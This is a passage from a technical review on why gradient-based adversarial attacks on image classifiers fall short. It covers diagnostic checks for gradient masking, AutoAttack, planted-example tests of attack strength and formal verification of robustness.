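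Random changes of the same size don't restore accuracy as JPEG compression does. Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the same attacked image. At ε = 1, this lowered accuracy on the attacked images from 23% to 7%. The recovery therefore depends on where JPEG changes the image, as well as on how large the changes are. One possible explanation is that small FGSM perturbations consist largely of detail that JPEG removes, but Dziugaite and colleagues say they don't yet understand why compression reverses these perturbations.

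Recent studies of other attacks also find that the quality setting matters. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that compression at quality 90 slightly weakened attacks on detectors of AI-made images, but the detectors generally still misclassified the attacked images. Stronger compression gave no further protection because it made the detectors less accurate.

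*DRIFT* (2026) tested adversarial patches that make robot-control models fail at their tasks. The attack succeeded only 2% of the time after JPEG compression at quality 50. When the attacker included JPEG in the PGD steps that produced the patch, the success rate rose to 28.7%.

JPEG rounds numbers internally, so an attacker who includes it in the attack needs a substitute for its gradient, as with other defences that shatter gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts that Guo and colleagues proposed JPEG as a very effective defence, which Shin and Song then bypassed entirely with a differentiable version. A low success rate after compression is therefore evidence that the finished examples are fragile, but only weak evidence that a model that receives JPEG-compressed inputs is robust.

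### Testing on a slightly different model

Developers often convert a trained network to a less precise number format before using it, for example by replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers. This slightly changes the logits, so an example that only just fools the original network might not fool the converted one.

Larger perturbations can survive the conversion. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), 7-step PGD examples made on a full-precision CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.05 also fooled its integer version. *Stochastic-Shield* (2021) found that 8-bit and 32-bit networks were equally vulnerable to attack. This suggests that lower precision offers little protection by itself, though the same examples may not fool both networks.

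Retraining usually changes a model far more than a new number format does. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) retrained a network on images compressed with JPEG2000. Under FGSM with ε = 0.02, the ordinary network was 62.7% accurate and the retrained one was 81.6% accurate. Some of this 19-point difference may come from examples that failed to transfer to the new weights, rather than from compression. Running the compressed examples on the original network would help separate the two effects.

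## Which checks show why an attack fell short?

Eight checks, run in order, can separate most of the causes. The first two catch mistakes in counting and testing. The other six examine or change one part of the attack at a time, to see which images that survived the original attack are then misclassified. Running all eight requires each original image, its true label, the candidate example before and after clipping, and the model's logits.

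### 1. Recount the successes

One check is to run the model on the original images, keep only those it classifies correctly, and calculate the share of them that the attack turned into errors. If this share matches the published figure for a similar model, the original success rate differed only because it used a different denominator.

This check also gives the clean accuracy. If that accuracy is far below the model's usual level, the labels or the preprocessing are probably wrong, and the later checks will mean little until the error is fixed.

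### 2. Replay the stored examples

One check is to run the same frozen model twice on the exact arrays that the attack produced. If the predictions differ between runs, something random is still switched on, such as dropout. If the two runs agree but don't match the predictions recorded during the attack, the test may have loaded different weights or a different number format. For defences that are random by design, Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the random choice to a single value. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

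The next check is to repeat the test with the saved image files. If an example fools the model as an array but not as a file, rounding, resizing or compression undid the attack.

### 3. Count zero gradients and near-zero losses

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. Standard attacks often failed on these models, even though none had a defence. To find out why, they checked whether the largest entry of each image's gradient was exactly zero. On a ResNet-20 trained on clear marks, it was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images tested. On a three-layer convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the 500 empty ones. A linear model had no zero gradients.

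The empty bubbles probably had bad gradients too. The three-layer network gave the wrong class an average probability of about 10⁻²¹, and the right class a probability that rounded to 1. At that confidence, rounding removes all of the gradient except the wrong class's part. What remains isn't zero, so counting zero gradients misses the problem. The loss is zero or very close to it, so it is worth counting losses that small as well.

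A zero gradient can also come from a component with no useful derivative, such as a rounding step. Computing the gradient of a single logit instead of the loss distinguishes this from saturation. If the logit's gradient looks normal, the cause is saturation. If it is also zero, something between the pixels and the logits is blocking it.

### 4. Measure the change that clipping left

Subtracting the original image from the finished example shows how much each pixel changed. If the largest change is only half of ε, the code has probably applied ε on the wrong scale. If many pixels with nonzero gradients haven't changed, clipping has cancelled their changes.

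The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. If gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i and δᵢ is its actual change, the share of the expected rise in the loss that remains is

Σ|gᵢ||δᵢ| / (ε · Σ|gᵢ|).

In the earlier linear example with mostly black pixels, this share was 60%. A share near 100% rules out clipping as the cause. If the share is low, the next check is to run the model on the unclipped array. If that array fools the model and the clipped one doesn't, clipping explains why the attack failed. The unclipped array still doesn't count as a success, because some of its pixel values are outside the valid range.

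### 5. Sweep ε, including smaller values

Trying many step lengths with the same gradient, from almost zero to well beyond the intended ε, can help show why an attack failed. If a shorter step fools the model, the full step overshot. If only a longer step does, the cause is ambiguous, since either the image was too far from the decision boundary or the step went in a poor direction.

The shortest steps also test the code. A very small step along an accurate, nonzero gradient must raise the loss. If the loss falls, the code may be using the wrong label or subtracting the step instead of adding it, or rounding may have made the gradient inaccurate.

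Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient for several networks. On undefended networks, the loss rose quickly and stayed high, while on robust ones it rose much less. On networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image but soon dropped.

### 6. Add a random first step

One check is to move the image to a random point within the budget, compute the gradient there, take the step and bring the result back within ε. Carlini and colleagues say that at least 10 random starting points have worked well. If an attack from one of these points fools the model, the gradient at the original image was a poor guide and a nearby point had a better one.

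Only a very large improvement from random starts suggests gradient masking, since they also help against undefended networks. Ten starts also give the attack ten extra attempts, so it helps to test the same random moves without the gradient step. If those alone fool the model, the success isn't due to the gradient.

### 7. Swap the loss

One check is to replace cross-entropy with the logit difference and take one step to close the gap between the true class and the runner-up. If this fools the model on images that had near-zero losses, saturation is the likely cause. Repeating the original attack in 64-bit arithmetic can confirm this, because it changes the precision but not the loss or its targets.

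If the new loss works on images that had ordinary losses, the wrong classes were probably pulling the gradient in different directions. A separate step towards each wrong class may then fool the model on more of these images.

The DLR loss requires a third-highest logit, so Mahmood and colleagues couldn't apply it directly to their two-class ballot models. They changed it into something close to the plain logit difference, which overcame the zero gradients.

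### 8. Try examples from another model

One check is to make examples with the same ε on a substitute model and run the target on them. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar to the target as possible, such as the same network without its defence, and examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

Comparing results image by image is useful because two attacks with the same success rate may fool the model on different images. If a transferred example succeeds where FGSM failed, then an adversarial example exists within the budget that FGSM didn't find using the target's own gradient. If the transferred example also fails, that is little evidence that the image is robust.

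### Five warning signs and their logic

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the changes falls short of 100%.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

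These results would be impossible if the stronger attack in each comparison were ideal. For example, an ideal attack can't do worse with a larger budget, because every smaller change is still allowed. At ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. A model with no randomness gives that grey a single label, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10%. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so an ideal attack reaches 100% success.

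Neither argument applies to FGSM, which tests only one point at each budget. At ε = 0.5, FGSM changes a pixel value of 0.3 to either 0.8 or, after clipping, 0. Only pure black and pure white pixels can become mid-grey. At ε = 1, every pixel with a nonzero gradient becomes black or white, in a pattern that depends on the original image. The model may still classify the resulting image correctly.

The comparison between one-step and iterative attacks assumes that both have the same perturbation limit. Zarras and colleagues gave PGD a much smaller limit than FGSM, so a higher success rate for FGSM there wouldn't be evidence of gradient masking. Gomes proposes treating a large lead for PGD over FGSM as another sign of masking. But PGD also led by 43 points on the ordinary ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs, so a large lead doesn't distinguish a masked network from an undefended one.

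A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run a black-box attack, so the best white-box attack can't be worse than the best black-box one. But FGSM is not the best white-box attack, and on the same ResNet-18, the black-box attack SPSA did much better. If FGSM were the only white-box attack tested, this would look like gradient masking, but PGD, which is also white-box, did just as well as SPSA.

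The black-box attack can also be too weak for a fair test. Because SPSA did worse than PGD, Yadav and colleagues concluded that most of their kernel machines don't mask gradients. But they estimated each SPSA gradient from only 16 samples, while Gomes used 256.

Attacks with no limit on the size of the changes can miss masking too. Gomes ran unlimited PGD on 25 networks and reached 0% accuracy on 24 of them, including five of the six that showed other signs of masking. *Keep It Real* tested defences that compress images before classifying them. All but one of its models failed under 400 steps of PGD with a large budget, and the paper takes this as evidence that the robustness of those that failed was real at smaller budgets. Gomes's result weakens that argument. An iterative attack is more informative when it falls short even without a limit. Mahmood and colleagues traced one such shortfall,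 on the convolutional ballot models, to numerical errors in the gradients.

For random search, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 points within the perturbation budget. If any of them fools the model, the model isn't robust on that image, even if other attacks failed. But FGSM tries only one point, so its failure where random search succeeds doesn't prove that the gradient is masked.

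FGSM is especially likely to fail the larger-budget check. On one network that Gomes trained on FGSM examples, accuracy rose when ε doubled, and that network had masked gradients. But Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack also got weaker at a larger budget on an ordinary Inception v3. A failed check with FGSM may therefore be due to the attack and not the model. Repeating the check with PGD is a better test of the model, if PGD uses enough steps that doubling them doesn't increase the success rate.

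### Passing the checks isn't proof

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to treat any defence that showed none of them as free of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

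Popovic and colleagues added this noise to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and attacked it with 10 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. The network was 60.6% accurate under this attack, compared with 50.9% without the noise. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%. The network was therefore about 6 points less robust with the noise than without it, although the first attack had made it look about 10 points more robust.

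*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still argues that its defence doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients partly because stronger attacks lower the defence's accuracy and white-box attacks succeed more often than a black-box one. Both results are reassuring, but the noise defence passed the same tests.

Some researchers measure the gradient's direction instead. Gomes calculated the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations at 8/255. It was between 0.58 and 0.79 for the defended networks with no signs of masking, and between 0.07 and 0.48 for the six with signs of it. The measure separates those groups well, but two ordinary networks scored 0.06 and 0.07. A low score means FGSM's direction is poor, but a defence may not be the cause.

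Low agreement between gradients doesn't rule out robustness. Durgule adversarially trained two networks, one at ε = 0.1 and one at ε = 0.2. The average cosine between successive gradients at the first PGD step was 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second. Yet under PGD at ε = 0.2, the network trained at ε = 0.2 kept 68% accuracy, while the other kept 8%.

Li and colleagues used a measure called FOSC to check whether an attack had finished its search. For an L∞ budget, ignoring the limits on pixel values, it equals

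ε‖g‖₁ − g · δ,

where g is the gradient at the finished example and δ is the total change to the image. FOSC is zero if every pixel has already moved by the full ε in the direction that the final gradient favours. In one of their unstable TRADES runs, FOSC changed sharply while accuracy under PGD hardly moved. The measure is unreliable on saturated networks, though. If g rounds to zero, FOSC is also zero, as if the attack had succeeded in maximising the loss.

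Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, built FOSC into an automatic testing tool and reports that the tool was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't count masked models the tool failed to flag.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of troubleshooting into six automatic tests, each with a suggested repair.

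| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the code can't compute it | Replace the faulty component when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
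| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the substitute but not the real target | Include every part of the target in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit | Change the loss |

Silent success affected the PGD code in four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Anyone using PGD to check an FGSM result should make sure the code keeps the best image. FGSM can't have this fault, because it takes only one step.

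Pintor and colleagues first check a few images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either fault can ruin the whole attack. After fixing any faults, they run the full attack and check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of these checks has found a problem, they try an unlimited attack.

They repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, then applied the repairs.

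| Defence | Accuracy in the original attack | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| Keeping only the largest outputs in each layer | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a layer that distorts gradients | 74% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejecting suspicious images | 75% | 3% |

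No indicator fired on an ordinary network with 0% accuracy under PGD or on an adversarially trained one with 48% accuracy under PGD. These results show that the indicators can find faults like these, but not how often they would miss a new kind. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences because others had already broken them, and they set the thresholds using the same models.

The unlimited attack failed on at least 2 of the 10 images tested for each of six newer defences, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But when Gomes ran unlimited PGD on three of the same published defences, each one's accuracy fell to 0%. The difference probably comes from how the two attacks worked, so even this indicator can reflect a problem with the attack rather than the model.

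### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist that covers the whole evaluation of a defence. They ask researchers to state what the attacker can do, report clean accuracy, release their code and model, and design attacks for the particular defence. They also ask researchers to plot success rate against budget, increasing the budget until the attack reaches 100%.

They advise against using FGSM as the only attack, because its inventors never meant it as a strong test of robustness. They also recommend counting an image as fooling the model if any attack in the evaluation succeeds on it. If two attacks each succeed on 60% of images, their combined success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, and it can't be calculated from the two separate rates.

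Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and ask readers not to follow it blindly. Many researchers didn't use the list, and Pintor and colleagues note that 13 defences published after it were again less robust than claimed. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the AutoAttack suite became popular in response to the advice because it combines varied attacks with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks.

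### An invented example with 1,000 images

Suppose a ten-class photograph classifier gets 940 of 1,000 test images right. After FGSM at ε = 8/255, it gets 420 of the saved images right, and someone reports a success rate of 58%. That figure includes the 60 images the classifier originally got wrong, which a recount shows are all still wrong. Without them, the attack succeeded on 520 of 940 images, or 55%.

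The table applies the checks in order and assigns each surviving image to the first one that explains it. All the numbers are invented.

| Check | Images explained | Images left | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the arrays instead of the saved files | 15 | 405 | Rounding or compression |
| Remove the clipping | 10 | 395 | Too little room to change pixels |
| Try shorter steps | 110 | 285 | Overshooting |
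| Add a random first step | 70 | 215 | Curvature or masking near the image |
| Swap the loss: images with near-zero losses | 88 | 127 | Saturation |
| Swap the loss: other images | 7 | 120 | Competing wrong classes |
| Use transferred examples | 30 | 90 | Misleading gradient, exact cause unknown |

Counting zero gradients and near-zero losses doesn't explain any images by itself, but it separates the two rows for the swapped loss.

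The order of the checks affects the totals, because the new loss might also have worked on some of the 70 images assigned to the random first step. A careful experimenter would therefore run every check on all 420 images and record the overlaps.

For 320 of the surviving images, the checks found an adversarial example with valid pixel values within the budget. Adding the original 520 brings the total to 840 of 940, or 89%. Of the other 100, 10 needed invalid pixel values and 90 survived every check. All 100 may be robust at this budget, or the checks may have missed the changes that would fool the model.

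## How can one find out whether the surviving images could be fooled at all?

In the invented example, 100 of the 940 images survived every check. Another attack might fool some of them, but no failed attack can show that the rest are robust. Lee and Chandrakasan point out that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A model that gets 60% of images right under one attack could have robust accuracy anywhere from 0% to 60%.

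A stronger attack lowers the upper bound on the share of images that cannot be fooled within the budget. A proof that no change within the budget fools the model on a given image raises the lower bound. On some small networks the two bounds meet, which gives the exact success rate of a perfect attack.

### More steps and more starting points

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples and attacked it with ε = 0.3. They found more errors as they searched longer.

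| Attack | Steps | Starting points | Accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% | – |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% | 3.2% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% | 7.1% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% | 8.5% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% | 9.6% |

The longest search succeeded on about a third more images than FGSM. On a CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, the success rate was 36% for FGSM, 43% for 7 steps of PGD and 48% for 20 steps.

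Extra steps let PGD correct its direction, and extra starting points help because where it ends up depends on where it starts. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) explain in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a run succeeds only if it starts in an adversarial example's "basin of attraction", the region from which PGD's steps lead to that example. If these basins fill 5% of the box of allowed changes, one random start has a 5% chance of success. Three starts, the number Durgule used to measure robust accuracy, have a 14% chance, and 20 have a 64% chance. If the basins fill only a millionth of the box, even thousands of starts will probably fail.

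To see how much a long search might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, but with similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. Runs with similar losses can still differ in whether they fool the model if those losses cluster near the decision boundary, which may be why restarts helped on MNIST.

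### AutoAttack

PGD's results depend on its settings, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run without any tuning. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with cross-entropy, a 100-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with a targeted form of the scale-invariant DLR loss, run separately for the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
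- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that gives the image a particular wrong label, again for nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that may query the model 5,000 times.

APGD begins with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole box. It checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 of its 100 steps, then more often. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving it returns to the best point found so far, so a bad stretch of the search does little harm. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 defended models.

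Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models that don't use randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, it was within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts that took much more computation.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of these models. Two are from Mądry's group, one uses TRADES, and the other two are defences by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues.

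| Model | Clean | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
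| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

No single attack is a reliable test on its own. APGD with cross-entropy hardly affected Pang's network, although two of the other attacks fooled it on every image. FAB never fooled Xiao's network, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy to about 20%. On the MNIST network, Square Attack did better than the three attacks that use gradients. This result means that a network can withstand PGD and still not be robust, but it doesn't refute Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, which covers only attackers who rely on gradients.

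### Current practice and current models

AutoAttack is still the usual standard. *RobustBench* uses it to rank defended models, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 of them for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 38 for CIFAR-100 at the same budget and 30 for ImageNet at 4/255. Papers often report simpler attacks alongside it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, for example, gives results for FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps and a Carlini–Wagner attack. It also gives the worst result for each image across these attacks, and a separate result for AutoAttack.

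AutoAttack is slow on large models. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that testing one large transformer on 1,000 images took 5.4 hours with an H100 graphics processor. Some researchers therefore shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and tests a quarter of the images, which gives accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on the leaderboard.

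AutoAttack also misses adversarial examples. According to Talluri, it was outperformed on 16 of 20 defended models by Margin Decomposition, an attack that deals with losses in which one term's gradient dominates another's. Talluri also describes how diffusion purification, a defence that uses an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it, collapsed under later tests. Earlier tests had computed its gradients incorrectly and sampled too little of its randomness. RobustBench allows for such discoveries by listing each model's best known accuracy under attack beside the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains. Wang and colleagues use both 50-step PGD and AutoAttack as references, but don't treat either as ground truth.

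Even so, many images survive everything researchers have tried. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues as the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. They reported an accuracy of about 94% on clean images and about 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Mądry's network was 44% accurate under the same attack. AutoAttack therefore fools the newer model on only about a fifth of the images it originally classified correctly, so if FGSM failed on four out of five of them, that would be no reason to suspect a bug.

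### Testing the attack on a model with a known answer

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) tests an attack by changing the model so that an adversarial example definitely exists. An attack that misses this example is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

They build a new two-class model for each test image:

1. Draw random points well inside the box around the image, and label these and the image itself 0.
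2. Draw one or more points at the full distance ε from the image, and label them 1.
3. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups.
4. Check that the new layer classifies all these points correctly. If it can't, skip the image.

Each point labelled 1 is now an adversarial example within the budget. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones. Otherwise an attack that fails on the original model because of saturation might pass the test.

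The experimenter then runs the original attack on these new models and scores it by the share of images on which it succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. As a control, they also try about as many random points as the attack used. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. Training the new layer on more points labelled 0 or placing the new decision boundary closer to the planted example makes the test harder.

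The test can separate weak attacks from strong ones. One defence had 32.32% accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As Zimmermann and colleagues moved the boundary closer to the planted example, the test scores of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB's stayed perfect.

The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. One of the remaining two was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, on which the attack scored 0.04. A bug let the network's batch-normalisation layers update their averages during the attack, so the model kept changing. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect score and cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence relied on a detector that the original attack did not account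 for. An attack that did account for it scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is good enough, since two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack used the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this because its two-class models always classify the original image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

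An attack can also fail the test and still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke defences scored below 0.95. FGSM would probably score low too, so the test is more useful for checking a PGD attack run on the images that survived FGSM.

### Proving that no adversarial example exists

For some networks, a program called a verifier can determine whether each surviving image could be changed to fool the model. Tjeng and colleagues turn the network into a set of equations and inequalities, then use a solver to check whether any valid image within the budget gives a wrong class a higher logit than the true class. The solver either finds such an image or proves that there isn't one.

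The ReLU units, which output their input x when it is positive and 0 otherwise, make this difficult. The verifier first calculates a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each unit's input over all allowed images. For example, a unit might subtract one pixel from another, with pixel values of 0.6 and 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the difference stays between 0.2 and 0.6, so the unit is always on and behaves like a linear function. With ε = 0.3, the difference can be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9, so the unit may be on or off.

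For each undecided unit, the verifier adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and requires the output y to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. The conditions therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and everything else in the problem is linear.

With k undecided units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of switch settings, although the solver can usually rule out most of them without checking each one. The number of undecided units therefore affects the solving time more than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLU units, at ε = 0.1. The network trained to be easy to verify had about 121 undecided units per image, and verification took 3.5 seconds on average. The other, trained on PGD examples, had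 about 546, and verification took an average of 136 seconds.

A verifier like this is complete, meaning it can settle every case given enough time. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they replace each undecided ReLU with looser conditions that are easier to calculate with. They produce a certified lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the loosened network has no adversarial example, the real one can't have one either. But an adversarial example found in the loosened network may not exist in the real one, so the image remains undecided. The bounds can also be very loose: on small MNIST networks with ordinary training, the best one was less than half the true distance.

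### Images on which PGD and the exact answer disagree

Tjeng and colleagues found the exact error rate for several MNIST networks, which shows how much PGD had missed. The networks below share one design, and each was trained to be provably robust at the ε shown. The last column excludes images that the model got wrong without an attack.

| ε | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of foolable images that PGD missed |
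|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD succeeded on about 18% of the images the network originally classified correctly. A perfect attack would have succeeded on 31%. The verifier found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, so the two disagreed only on images where PGD had missed one.

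Most of PGD's misses were images whose nearest adversarial example was almost ε away. PGD nearly always succeeded when an adversarial example was close to the original, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues had expected this, because when the nearest adversarial example is far away, adversarial examples probably fill less of the box and have smaller basins of attraction. They warn that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples just within ε, which would make it look robust under PGD when it isn't.

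Better attacks can find some of the adversarial examples that weaker ones miss. For a larger MNIST network at ε = 0.3, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 80.30%, while the verifier showed that the true value was between 75.81% and 75.88%. The verifier gave a range because it ran out of time on some images. On what appears to be the same network, Lee and Chandrakasan got 78.96% using PGD with five random starts, and 77.35% when they also corrected the gradients for saturation and for units that switch on or off. The second figure closes about two-thirds of the gap between the first PGD result and the verifier's.

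Even without an exact verifier, the accuracy a model keeps under attack can be very close to the accuracy it has been proved to keep. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's tests classified 98.38% of the clean test images correctly. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, and the model's designers had proved it robust on at least 93.32% of the images. A perfect attack would therefore succeed on between 4.5% and 5.1% of the images the model originally classified correctly, and only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided.

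### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested was a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 107,496 units. At 8/255, the verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But the training that made the network easy to verify also made it much less accurate, and it classified just 27% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy was between 22.40% and 22.71%, about half that of Mądry's network under AutoAttack.

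Verifiers are now tested on much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear bounds on each layer's outputs, then splits undecided cases into smaller ones. One set of problems uses VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, which is far easier to check than a change to every pixel. Another set uses CIFAR-100 networks up to about the size of a ResNet-18.

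Transformers are harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers have only two and three layers, classify about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and are tested with a perturbation budget of just 1/255. The organisers first removed every image on which PGD could fool the model with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and every image that a quick verifier could prove robust. That leaves the kind of image in question here, where a very long search finds no adversarial example but a simple proof of robustness also fails. A verification tool has 100 seconds to decide each one.

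Proofs also have limits unrelated to size. A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the network runs on rounded numbers, so an image very close to the decision boundary can be correctly classified in the proof and misclassified on a real computer. The competition runs every claimed adversarial example through one fixed version of the software. It accepts those that miss the boundary by no more than 0.0001, but doesn't use them to overrule another tool's proof. Verifiers can also contain bugs, and Talluri reports that the SoundnessBench benchmark exposed some in three established verifiers.

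The gap is still wide for the models at the top of RobustBench. WideResNet-94-16 is much deeper than any network described in this competition, and its 74% robust accuracy is only an upper bound from four attacks. Some images that survive AutoAttack probably have adversarial examples within the budget, but nobody yet knows how many.
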